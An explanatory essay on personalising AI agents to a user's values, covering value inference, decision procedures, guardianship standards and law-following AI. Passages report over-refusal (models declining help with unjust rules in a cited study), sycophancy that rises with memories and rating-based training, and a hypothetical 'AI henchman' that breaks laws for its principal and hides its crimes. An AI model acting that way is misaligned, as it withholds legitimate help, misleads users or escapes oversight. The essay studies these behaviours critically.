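The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. This resembles the pattern in Meta's study, where models mostly gave secular, self-expressive answers. Yun and colleagues suspect that the model inherited this bias from its training data. If so, more chat may not fully correct it, because a model may fall back on its own biases where it lacks information about the person.

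The model's explanations for its answers show how individual errors arose. One participant had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and the model inferred that he didn't care about being wealthy and rated its importance to him at 2. He had rated it 5. Another enjoyed teasing and "psychoanalysing" the chatbot, and the model rated his desire for power over people at 5. He had rated it 2 and seems just to have been curious. The model inferred that a third didn't care about national security because he had never discussed it. He had rated it 5, but began to doubt his answer after reading the model's explanation.

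Some disagreements were not due to errors by the model. One woman realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another had rated caring for nature at 5, but thought the model's rating of 2 was fair because she did little about it. It is for her to decide whether she values nature less than she had said or doesn't live up to that value. When participants compared charts of their values without knowing the source of each, a quarter of them preferred the model's chart to the one from their own answers.

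By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, though feeling understood is weak evidence that the model was accurate. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes VAPT as a way to study people's perceptions rather than a validated scale. The sample was small and young, and the researchers recruited it through their own networks. The results are most useful as a list of ways a fluent model can misread someone.

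### Habits, passing interests and gifts

The choice model treats every purchase as a fresh decision, but many aren't. Marta has bought the same oat milk every Saturday for three years and stopped comparing brands after the first carton. Her agent has about 150 receipts, but they are evidence of roughly one choice, which she made when prices were different. The agent should group identical purchases and pay more attention to what she buys when the shop runs out, because then she has to choose again.

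An agent can mistake curiosity for a value. If Marta reads six articles about beekeeping in one evening, she may just have seen a film about it. Reading takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of what she would give up for bees. Paying for a course or asking her landlord about keeping hives on the roof would be stronger evidence. By definition, a value guides someone across many situations, so the agent should wait until it sees the same concern in different kinds of choice before adding it to her profile.

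Purchases for other people are easy to misread because the buyer is trying to satisfy somebody else's taste. Suppose Marta, a vegetarian, buys her father a hunting knife. An agent that takes this as a sign of her own interests may suggest hunting trips. The agent can still learn from the purchase that she wants to please her father, even if that means compromising her principles somewhat. It might be able to work out who the knife was for from the delivery address, the gift wrapping or a birthday in the calendar.

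Saver 2's missile shares may have a similar explanation. If saver 2 also manages their mother's investments, the shares could be hers, so the agent should find out whose account paid for them before it brings up landmines.

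## Turning a value profile into decisions

Suppose Marta's agent has a value profile that it can trust, and she asks it to find her a new apartment. The agent still has to get from a list of things she cares about to a signed lease. It can do this in four steps:

1. Remove every option that the law or the provider forbids, which leaves the permitted set.
2. Pick out the values in the profile that the decision affects.
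3. Rank the remaining options by those values.
4. Act on the ranking, ask Marta, or decline to choose.

Suppose two apartments with the same rent pass the first step. One is a short bicycle ride from her office. The other is next door to her mother but a 40-minute drive from work.

For the second step, the agent can multiply Marta's weight for each value by its relevance, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh do:

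| Value | Marta's weight | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Achievement | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Caring | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The weights are centred scores, so −0.3 means achievement is slightly below average for Marta, not that she wants to fail. Nature has the largest weight, but the choice affects it only through the commute, so caring ranks first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh keep the top two values, which here are caring and nature.

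These scores rank Marta's values. To rank apartments, the agent must also judge how well each one serves each value. Suppose it gives the apartment near her mother 9 out of 10 for caring and 3 for nature, and the one near her office 3 and 8. The totals are 9.0 and 7.2, so the apartment near her mother wins. But if the agent had rated nature's relevance at 1 instead of 0.5, the one near her office would have won by 12.0 to 10.8. The result therefore depends on a language model's guess about how much a commute has to do with nature. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same situation may involve different values for different people, but their method uses the same relevance judgements for everybody.

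The order of the options can also distort a ranking. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play their participants, talk to four chatbots and rank them. It ranked the first-listed chatbot best 45% of the time and the last-listed one 7% of the time, while real people showed only a slight bias towards the last. An agent should rank the apartments several times, shuffling them each time, and distrust a winner that changes with the order.

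In the fourth step, the agent can act if one option is clearly ahead and a mistake would be easy to undo. Neither condition holds for a two-year lease that depends on a guess about relevance, so asking Marta is well worth the interruption. The agent should decline when no permitted option is good enough. If Marta won't pay more than €1,200 a month and both apartments cost €1,400, the agent should rent neither and tell her that it found nothing suitable.

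### Why the agent should use only part of the profile

It might seem safer to skip the second step and let the agent consider everything it knows about Marta. Agents have tended to do worse that way. Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptArena*, gave web agents 480 vague requests from ten invented users, each with a profile of 12 kinds of preference. For example, an agent might have to work out how long a journey would take for someone who prefers to cycle. The best agent completed 82.9% of the tasks when it received only the preference that mattered, but 68.3% when it received the user's whole profile. It had the information it needed both times, but with the whole profile it also had to find it. (With no profile, it completed 7.7%.)

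An agent can also apply a genuine preference at the wrong time. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which a user has the same preference and makes the same request, but the preference should guide only one of the two answers. In one pair, the user wants advice on what to buy at a market's coffee counter, and will drink only single-origin coffee that someone has poured by hand. The user's wristband has plenty of credit in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 recommended the hand-poured coffee in the first. In the second, it still followed the preference and told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

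The eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, used the preference in both answers in 71 to 92% of pairs and handled both situations properly in only 4 to 18%. Even when a model had chosen the right replies from a ready-made list, it usually still used the preference in both answers it wrote itself. These figures exclude answers that hedged between two possibilities, and another model judged the rest. Someone who cares a lot about coffee might also agree with Claude's answer about the urn.

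Unselected memories can also make agents too agreeable. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), failures due to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 19.3% without stored memories to between 37.5% and 44.9% with them. The memories also biased the settings agents chose when using tools, which is more worrying in an agent that can spend money.

Shortening a profile seems to do little harm. *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a method that cut the average profile from 741 to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with almost no loss of quality. In another test, the researchers replaced each user's information with similar information about somebody else, and their quality index fell only from 100 to 99.1. So some of a profile's benefit may come from background that has little to do with the individual.

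### Testing the selection of values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh test the second step most directly. They picked 152 profiles from the questionnaire results of 959 people from a nationally representative American sample. The profiles differed as much as possible, with eight for each of the 19 values that could rank highest. They then had language models write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, a person has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but accepting it means leaving a sister with newborn twins and three older neighbours who rely on this person for medicine deliveries.

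The main test combined all 152 profiles with 132 dilemmas held back from training. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the advice. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values, and the researchers compared the order of those ratings with the order of the values in the person's profile. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. GPT-4o graded the logic of each reply from 1 to 5.

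| What the model had | Rank correlation with the profile | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and added training | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic details made almost no difference. The full profile helped, but the selected values helped more and damaged the logic less. Results were similar on Qwen3-8B, another small model, and the selected values also outperformed the full profile on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model.

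The instructions with the selected values also named up to two relevant values that mattered less to the person. For Marta, the instructions would have been to prioritise caring and nature over achievement. When the researchers removed the lower priorities in a smaller test, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from telling the model which relevant values matter less to the person.

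Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one small add-on to the model for each of the 19 values, rather than for each person, using pairs of replies in which one expressed the value and the other didn't. For each person and dilemma, they switched on the add-ons for the two selected values. With a profile that put achievement and self-direction near the top, every version that used the person's values recommended the residency. The versions that didn't use those values recommended staying at home.

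Self-enhancement values, such as dominance and wealth, were the hardest to express. Among people who valued dominance most, the correlation rose from −0.04 with no information about the person to 0.41 with the best method. Among those who valued nature most, it rose from 0.24 to 0.61. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious, prosocial tendencies interfere. If so, an agent would represent a ruthless principal less faithfully than a kind one. A salesman who wants his agent to bargain hard probably wouldn't welcome that, though some people may.

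The fall in logical quality may be smaller than GPT-4o's grades suggest. When 52 people graded a sample of the replies, the average fell only from 4.10 to 3.88, so GPT-4o may have marked replies down for some of their values as well as for their reasoning.

Human readers also noticed less of a change in values. Fifty-one people rated how strongly replies expressed the values that the method had selected. Replies written without information about the person averaged 4.44 out of 6, and those written with the selected values averaged 4.62, a small improvement. Nobody did the same check on the trained version, so its correlation of 0.522 rests on a model's ratings.

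The dilemmas were synthetic too, and designed to contain a conflict. Of 10,000 real chatbot requests the study examined, only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a similar conflict. The participants whose profiles the study used never saw the advice written for them, because the aim was to express their values, not to predict their choices. The study is good evidence for selecting values before consulting a profile, but it can't show whether Marta would be happier living next door to her mother.

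### Supplying the profile as text or training on it

In *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, Sosebee (2026) distinguishes two ways of personalising an agent. Context engineering gives the agent written information about the person's values when it acts, while training changes the model itself.

A written description of a person's values can hold much of what an agent needs. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that such descriptions kept at least 70% of the useful information in examples of people's ratings, and contained more useful information than their demographic details did. A person can also read the description in a minute and change any line of it.

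But a model may not act on the preferences it reads. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on people's preferences about how an agent should help them. Systems that searched stored notes for relevant entries did no better than an agent with no memory, partly because they could store a preference and then fail to find it when it was needed. Even when given the right preference, an agent often kept to the model's usual behavior.

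Kirk and colleagues also got disappointing results from written descriptions. Participants preferred the first reply from a model given a description of them 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the same kind of model without one. Models that had learned from ratings did better than both. However, much of the descriptions' disadvantage came from the shorter replies they produced, and the study used fairly small models with unrefined prompts. The best current models would probably make better use of the descriptions.

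The models trained on ratings scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and participants tended to reward them for it. A model trained to please Marta may learn to praise her choice of apartment when it should warn her about the damp.

Sosebee suggests combining text and training through deliberative alignment, in which a developer trains a model to reason from a written specification before it answers. The specification normally contains the developer's rules, but it could describe one user's values instead. Saver 2's specification might include a paragraph on why the pension should avoid arms manufacturers, an exception for airport radar, and a warning not to give up so much return that retirement is delayed past 67.

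Saver 2 could check the whole specification before training began. After training, it would still show what the model was supposed to learn, but not whether the model had learned it. If saver 2 later changed the retirement age to 65, the trained model would keep using 67 until someone retrained it. A model that reads the specification before each decision would use the new age immediately. Sosebee offers the idea as part of a framework for discussion and reports no results.

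### Gwern's guardian angel

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025), an independent writer on AI, proposes taking training much further by replacing the all-purpose assistant with a model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences. The model would train on that person's emails, chat logs and other writing, then keep training on whatever they write next. In this continued training, called dynamic evaluation, the model would predict the person's next word, compare its prediction with what they wrote, and adjust itself. Gwern reasons that a model can't predict someone's words very well without some grasp of what they value.

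The proposal is partly a reaction to chatbot memories, which Gwern describes as storing simple facts like "lives in San Francisco". Gwern also complains that correcting an ordinary model is a waste of time, because the correction never changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In the proposed system each correction becomes training data, so the person should rarely have to make it twice.

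The agent would also ask the person whenever it was unsure. It could estimate its uncertainty by running several copies of the model, each trained slightly differently, and checking whether they disagree. The person would answer many questions at first, and later only a few hard ones a day.

All this is expensive. Learning from a piece of text takes about twice as much computation as reading it, so doing both takes more than three times the normal amount, and running several copies multiplies that again. Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, and expects the price to fall quickly. Ordinary users may not see the appeal yet. In hypothetical bids, Kirk and colleagues' participants valued the individually trained model at $0.43 a week more than the generic one, and only $0.10 more than the one trained on everybody's ratings. However,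 that system was far more modest than Gwern's, and it only chatted.

Nobody can read a person's values off the weights of a model. Gwern would keep a dated, append-only log of everything the model has learned from. People can add to this log but not rewrite it. The person can inspect it, and a developer can use it to train a replacement. But the log shows only the evidence, so it might contain every message in which Marta mentions haggling without showing what the model concluded from them.

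Correcting that conclusion could be difficult. Gwern notes that it is hard to make a model unlearn something, and cites research showing that models can fail to learn negations from training text. If the model has learned that Marta dislikes haggling, training it on the sentence "Marta doesn't dislike haggling" may not help much. If the conclusion were in a written profile instead, she could delete it.

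Emulation also has a problem that better training won't necessarily solve. Learning to predict a person's next word doesn't teach an agent which habits that person would like to lose. A model that perfectly predicts a man who has tried four times to quit smoking will predict that he buys cigarettes tomorrow. Gwern, however, wants an agent to help people develop their ideals and to produce what they would have produced "but better".

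Gwern began exploring a prototype in summer 2026, starting with about a gigabyte of personal writing, but the proposal gives no results. Few people have written nearly as much, so success with Gwern would only be a first step.

The main options compare as follows:

| Method | Cost | What the person can inspect | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile supplied as text | A few hundred extra tokens per decision | The whole profile | Edit a line |
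| Profile with shared training for each value | Training once for everybody, plus the text | The profile, but not the effects of training | Change a weight in the profile |
| Training on a personal specification | A training run for each person and each major revision | The specification, but not what the model learned | Edit it and retrain |
| Continual training on one person's writing | More than three times normal running costs | The log, but not the model's conclusions | Add corrections, or retrain from the log |

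Shared training looks like a sensible compromise for now. Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept the person's values in a short list of numbers outside the model, and they estimate that all their experiments cost about $900. Continual training may eventually capture things nobody can put into words, but today it would cost a principal much more and make the agent harder to correct.

### When the profile doesn't cover the decision

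Suppose Marta takes the apartment next to her mother, and is on a flight when the landlord writes. The previous tenant has left an elderly cat, and the landlord wants to know by midnight whether Marta will keep it. Her profile has no entry about pets. The agent would normally ask her, but she won't land until morning.

Guardianship law deals with a similar problem, because a guardian has to decide for somebody who can't. It has two main standards. Under *substituted judgment*, the guardian makes the choice the person would have made. Under *best interests*, the guardian does what is good for the person by more general criteria, such as health, safety and financial security.

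To apply substituted judgment, Marta's agent would look for indirect evidence of whether she would want to adopt a cat. If she fed a neighbour's cat last summer and sent her sister eleven photographs of it, she might say yes. Under best interests, the agent would probably say no, because a cat brings vet's bills and years of responsibility, and few people want software to make that decision for them.

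The law often combines what the person would choose with what is in their best interests. In the United States, a model guardianship act from 2017 requires guardians to make the decision they reasonably believe the person would make, unless it would cause unreasonable harm. If they can't work out that decision, they use the person's best interests. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 starts from best interests, but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

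The case for substituted judgment is that people are entitled to unusual lives. A guardian who considered only a person's financial security would never let them give money away, yet many people support relatives or a church. An agent that always did what was generally sensible would gradually make its principal's life more like everyone else's.

The case for deciding by a person's best interests is that proxies are often wrong about what the person would choose. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and their potential proxies tried to predict the answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time, and were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the proxy or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes. In a 2001 study by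 Fagerlin and colleagues, proxies' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'. A language model could make a similar mistake by filling gaps in a profile with its usual secular, self-expressive answers.

Models aren't obviously better proxies than relatives. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the four conversations the participant had held, and asked it to rank them as that person would. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants weren't perfectly consistent either, and ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 69% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

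The pension example shows how accurate a guess has to be. If the agent can't reach its principal, who is equally likely to be saver 1 or saver 2, fund B is the best-interests choice. As with the savers' own answers, a guess is worth acting on only if it is right more than about 79% of the time. At the relatives' 68%, the average total would be 6.25, compared with 6.4 for simply choosing B. (Medical decisions and pensions are very different, so 68% is only an illustration.)

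This suggests that the agent can use both standards, starting with what would suit most people and departing from it when the evidence about this person is strong enough to justify the risk. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. A few photographs may be enough to choose a birthday card with a cat on it, but they are weak evidence for a decision to adopt a cat.

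The agent also has an advantage over many guardians, because Marta can correct it in the morning. It should therefore look for an option that keeps the decision open, even if it wouldn't otherwise rank that option first. It could ask the landlord to wait until Marta lands, and offer to pay for a few days of cat food. It shouldn't then add "likes cats" to her profile, because the agent made that offer and Marta hasn't yet agreed to it.

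## Deciding when the person's values conflict with the rules

An agent that removes forbidden options before ranking the rest never has to weigh a rule against its principal's wishes. But the principal may know about an option the agent removed and want it. Saver 1 reads about fund C in a foreign newspaper, likes its returns and tells the agent to buy it. By saver 1's weights, C scores 9.0, while fund A, the best licensed fund, scores 6.8.

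The agent can respond in four ways. It can follow the rule and say that it is doing so, look for a lawful way to get saver 1 most of what they want, refer the decision to saver 1, or refuse to take part. The best response depends on what stands in the way:

| Conflict with | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A clear law | Pensions may not hold unlicensed funds | Refuse to buy C, say why, and look for a lawful alternative |
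| An unclear or unjust law | Residents may or may not be allowed to buy C from abroad, or only men may buy it | Explain the problem, try lawful routes first, and refer any real legal risk to the saver |
| Provider policy | C is now licensed, but the provider's agents may not buy it | Comply, say whose rule it is, and explain how to buy C without the agent |
| Other people's interests, where no rule applies | Saver 1 wants fund A, but has to share a fund with saver 2 | Raise the matter with saver 1, and refuse only if the harm is serious |

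### A clear law

If the rules clearly bar pensions from holding unlicensed funds, the agent should refuse to buy C and tell saver 1 why. Buying A instead without telling saver 1 would be just as lawful, but they would think that they owned C or that the agent considered A the better fund. Once saver 1 knows about the ban, they can ask a lawyer about it or complain to the regulator. The agent can also ask what attracted saver 1 to C. If it was the return, there may be a licensed fund with similar holdings. If saver 1 is about to emigrate, they may prefer to wait.

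*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for treating the law as a firm limit. It defines a loyal agent as one that consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. A loyal agent can be law-following, meaning that it refuses to break the law, or it can be an "AI henchman" that breaks the law whenever that serves the principal. A henchman may still obey a law to avoid risk, just as a drug smuggler may keep to the speed limit because the police could seize his cargo if they stopped him.

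Fund C would bring saver 1 an extra 2.2 points. If getting caught would be as bad for saver 1 as losing 20 points, a henchman would buy C whenever the chance of that was below 11%. A law-following agent wouldn't do this calculation.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI henchmen to be better at crime than human accomplices. An AI agent has no selfish reason to testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and its memory may be erasable. It might also hide its crimes from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

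A developer could instead restrain agents with its own moral principles. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law, because elected legislators make it, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about what it means. They cite Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, leading many people to worry that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. If an agent has to overrule saver 1, saver 1 has more reason to accept a law they could vote to change than a view held by some of the provider's staff.

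This case is stronger for a police force's agent than for saver 1's. O'Keefe and colleagues are most enthusiastic about requiring AI agents used in government to follow the law, because legal immunities make it hard to sue over government abuses. They are unsure what the law should require of private developers. They also don't think an agent must obey every law, since refraining from murder matters far more than refraining from jaywalking.

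The licensing rule is somewhere in between. It exists mainly to protect savers from bad funds, so saver 1 might reasonably ask why they can't waive the protection. One answer is that a fraudulent fund could have the same brochure as C. If agents bought unlicensed funds whenever their principals felt confident, the rule would not protect the people it was meant for, because victims of fraud are usually confident too.

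*Law-Following AI* developed from a series of posts that O'Keefe published in 2022. In the discussion of the first, *Law Following AI 1*, a commenter objected that an AI system that had learned human preferences would follow any obviously good law anyway. That might be true of a system that had learned everybody's preferences, but a personal agent learns only one person's, and many laws protect other people from that person. Another comment makes a similar point, that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it.

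### An unclear or unjust law

The law may be less clear. European Union rules, for example, let a foreign investment firm serve a client who approaches it entirely on the client's own initiative. If saver 1's country has a similar rule, saver 1 could probably write to C's managers after reading the newspaper article. It is harder to say whether the saver made the approach on their own initiative if an AI agent found the fund while searching the world's markets.

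O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to settle such a question. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then act on eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties its judgement to an institution with the authority to rule. The prediction would need limits, because an agent shouldn't conclude that buying C is legal just because the judge takes bribes or because it could hide the evidence. Some questions also never reach a court, so there is no ruling to predict.

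If the agent thinks a court would probably allow the purchase, it still has to decide whether "probably" is enough. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent should avoid every action that might turn out to be unlawful, partly because some disobedience helps legal systems develop. A personal agent can reasonably consider who would suffer if its prediction were wrong. Saver 1 would pay any fine for buying C, so the agent can explain the doubt, suggest asking the regulator, and then let saver 1 choose. It should be more cautious if the mistake would harm someone who hasn't agreed to the risk.

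The agent may also find a loophole, such as setting up a foreign company to hold C on saver 1's behalf. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* discusses agents that obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues want agents to respect both the wording and the purpose, but they point out that human lawyers routinely exploit loopholes for their clients. Saver 1 could fairly complain if a neighbour with an expensive lawyer owned C and saver 1 didn't.

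Human agents can also use discretion. A human adviser might overlook a form that arrives a day late, and a taxi driver might break the speed limit to get a passenger to hospital. Legislators partly rely on this and write many laws expecting imperfect enforcement. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report the worry that agents that comply automatically could give rarely enforced rules much more force than legislators intended. Their example is European data protection law, which could work very differently if software checked the whole internet for violations.

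Giving agents the same discretion as people could also go wrong. One lenient adviser affects a few dozen clients, but a lenient model could overlook the same late form for millions of people on the same day. That would effectively change the deadline without a vote by any legislature.

Unjust laws are a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues think an aligned system clearly should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases more ambiguous, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too politically weak to get it repealed. An agent that decided for itself which laws to obey could erode the rule of law. One possible safeguard is to have agents put international human rights above domestic laws that violate them. This would help with a law that let only men buy C, but probably not with an ordinary bad tax.

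Current models seem to defer to rules too readily. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven model families on requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined to help 75% of the time, even when the request raised no other safety concern and the model had discussed what was wrong with the rule. The test cases were synthetic, and the result depends on the researchers' view of which rules need not be obeyed. Still, it suggests that recognising a bad rule often doesn't change what a model does.

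An agent can do a lot for its principal without breaking an unjust law. If only men may buy fund C, a woman's agent can explain the law, look for exemptions, find a group challenging it in court, and help her write to her representative. It can also decline to report other women who have bought the fund. If she then asks it to forge a man's signature, the decision is much harder, because she could go to prison and the agent can't. Telling her about that risk is part of serving her, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should help. Kolt and colleagues don't resolve such cases either.

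Obeying the law may also be impossible when two countries' laws conflict. Working out which laws apply, as Marta's agent did for the guitar, doesn't help if both do. Suppose saver 1's tax office demands the names of everyone else who invested in C, and secrecy law in C's home country forbids disclosing them. Before buying C, the agent can avoid the conflict by choosing another fund. Once it has bought C, it will break one law or the other, so saver 1 needs a lawyer.

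### Provider policy and loyalty to the principal

Suppose C gets its licence, but C is three years old and the company that supplies saver 1's agent doesn't let its agents buy funds less than five years old. The agent should comply, because saver 1 accepted the company's terms, but saver 1 is free to buy C without the agent. The agent should therefore tell saver 1 that the rule is the company's and explain how to place the order by hand.

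How the agent refuses also matters. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues suggests that an agent might respond with empathy and try to calm things down when a user asks it to break the law. It also warns that agents could learn to discriminate. For example, a model might learn that men commit more violent crime and refuse a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. A personal agent is probably more prone to this than an ordinary chatbot, because it knows far more about its user and is supposed to treat people differently.

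A conflict with provider policy is more troubling if the provider gains from the rule, for example if it bans C because it earns a commission on A. The idea of fiduciary loyalty is useful here. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has accepted a position of trust and must act in the other person's interests rather than their own. Kolt and colleagues describe proposals to impose this duty on AI systems, requiring them to act strictly in their users' best interests while avoiding wrongdoing.

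Participants at the workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet all the conditions that traditionally justify fiduciary duties. Such a duty could bind the provider or the AI system itself. Some lawyers think it includes obeying the law, in which case it wouldn't require the agent to buy C while C was unlicensed. The duty would matter more where the provider's interests differ from saver 1's, as they do over the commission on A.

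A more ambitious proposal at the workshop would give AI systems duties to many parties, perhaps including the general public. This might keep agents from harming others in ways the law doesn't cover. But saver 1's agent might then side with somebody else, and saver 1 would need to know when to expect that.

Krier relies more on competition to keep agents loyal, but users may not realise that an agent is serving them badly, as with the $601 fare. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse deals without noticing.

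Even if users could judge loyalty perfectly, competition wouldn't necessarily favour agents that obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that every legal constraint hinders the principal's goals to some degree, and that many ordinary people wouldn't mind an agent that broke the law in small ways for them. If one provider's agents refuse to buy unlicensed funds and another's don't, saver 1 has a reason to switch to the second. So competition could reward both loyalty and lawbreaking, unless the state makes it costly to supply agents that break the law for their users.

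### Other people's interests, where no rule applies

Laws and policies don't cover everything that people can do to one another. Suppose savers 1 and 2 run a small business, and its pension scheme can hold only one fund. C is unlicensed again, so they have to choose between A and B. Choosing A over B would leave saver 1 better off by 0.6 points and saver 2 worse off by 2.2 points. Saver 1's agent could push hard for A without breaking any rule, and a perfectly loyal agent might do so.

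In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that AI systems should be aligned with standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than with an individual's preferences. They also argue that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. People already judge human assistants in this way. An executive's assistant should get the boss a good table, but most people would think less of one who lied to a colleague to get it. On this view, saver 1's agent may argue for A, but it may not mislead saver 2 about what A holds.

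Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, go further and describe how an agent could work out what people would agree to. Contractualism is the idea that people with different values should live by terms that they would all accept in a fair negotiation. One way to find such terms is to choose the arrangement *x* with the largest Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash:

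Δ*u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) × Δ*u*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) × … × Δ*u<sub>N</sub>*(*x*)

Each Δ*u* is how much one of the *N* people gains compared with having no agreement. If the partners can't agree, suppose that their money stays in cash, which is worth 4 points to each of them:

| Fund | Saver 1's gain | Saver 2's gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.12 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.6 | 5.72 |

B scores much higher. The gains are multiplied, so an option that leaves one person with almost nothing scores badly even if it suits the other very well.

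Real negotiations take time, so Levine and colleagues propose that an agent should use cheaper methods when less is at stake. It could simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everybody behaved in the same way, or apply a rule that people have already agreed on. Out of the available methods *m*, it would choose the one with the highest value of

E[Δ*u*<sub>1</sub>(*x<sub>m</sub>*) × … × Δ*u<sub>N</sub>*(*x<sub>m</sub>*) − *C*(*m*, *x<sub>m</sub>*)]

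Here *x<sub>m</sub>* is the arrangement the method produces, *C* is the method's cost, and E is the average over whatever the agent is unsure about. Choosing a pension for two is probably worth a conversation between the partners. To decide who buys the coffee, their agents can use a rule such as taking turns.

Laukkonen and colleagues offer a third alternative, in which AI systems aim at human flourishing as each user defines it. They reject satisfying preferences without considering whether those preferences are appropriate, but they distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". If saver 1 tells the agent to object whenever they chase last year's best-performing fund, an objection is consented guidance. It would be imposition if the provider decided that everyone should invest cautiously and made the agent nag them about it. Of the three proposals, this is the closest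 to personal alignment, because the person chooses the higher goal.

An individualist could reply that negotiated standards may override minorities. Levine and colleagues think that contractualism prevents one party from imposing its view, since everybody has to gain from the agreement. But people who would have very little without a deal can gain from one and still get a small share. Suppose two people divide 10 points between them. If both would otherwise get nothing, the Nash product is largest when they take 5 each. If one of them could get 6 points elsewhere, it is largest when that person takes 8 and the other takes 2. People without alternatives are often in a minority, and this formula would give them the smaller share. One of the other versions of contractualism that Levine and colleagues mention looks for terms nobody could reasonably reject, and it might treat such people better.

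Many decisions don't require an agreement. If the business could hold two funds, saver 1 could have A and saver 2 could have B. A standard that put both in B would then leave saver 1 worse off by 0.6 points for no good reason.

The individualist can also point out that negotiated standards, like laws, leave many choices open. A pension adviser could recommend either fund and still be honest, competent and attentive. Standards for a social role seem much more useful for deciding how an agent may treat other people than for deciding what its principal should buy.

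### Bounds on personalization

*The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models...* (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen and colleagues, presents a three-tier framework for limiting personalization. Like Krier's layers, the tiers let users tailor a model within bounds set by national or international authorities and the model's supplier.

Krier is mainly concerned with letting agents serve their users, while Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues also worry about the harms this could cause. A closely personalized model needs a lot of private information about its user, who could come to rely on it too much. Personalized models could also increase polarization across society if each one gives its user the answers that people with similar views like to hear. These risks are reasons to restrict some personalization even when the user enjoys it and it harms nobody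 else directly.

The tiers show who may set a limit but not where it should be. A provider might reasonably stop its agents from flattering users who are making dangerous decisions. If it also stopped them from recommending any fund with an ethics score below 5, it would rule out A and impose its own values on saver 1. The framework would allow both limits. It also does little to resolve the argument between the business partners, because nothing in the upper two tiers applies to it.

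### When many agents are loyal at once

Agents can also harm people when each of them serves its principal well. Suppose Peter isn't sure where his wife will want to eat, so his agent, Adam, books tables at five restaurants and cancels four of them an hour before dinner. This suits Peter and is legal. If everybody's agent did the same, restaurants would seem fully booked but have empty tables every night, and many people would fail to get a booking.

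In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned agents isn't necessarily an aligned group. Großmann discusses an experiment in which De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it kept to its own default opinion, and found that conformity could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow Claude's constitution. These organisations achieved business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical.

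Großmann concedes that none of the experiments shows the agents were perfectly aligned initially. The experiments also use different definitions of alignment, and following a default opinion is very different from knowing what Peter values. The restaurant case relies less on such experiments, because it would arise even if every agent completely understood its principal.

Agents make this sort of problem more likely because they greatly reduce the effort a task takes. Großmann points out that many institutions depend on the effort it takes to use them. Saver 1, annoyed that C has no licence, could send the regulator 400 separate complaints without an agent, but hardly anyone would spend a month writing them. An agent could do it in minutes. If thousands of savers' agents did so, the regulator couldn't read them all and might miss a complaint about a real fraud.

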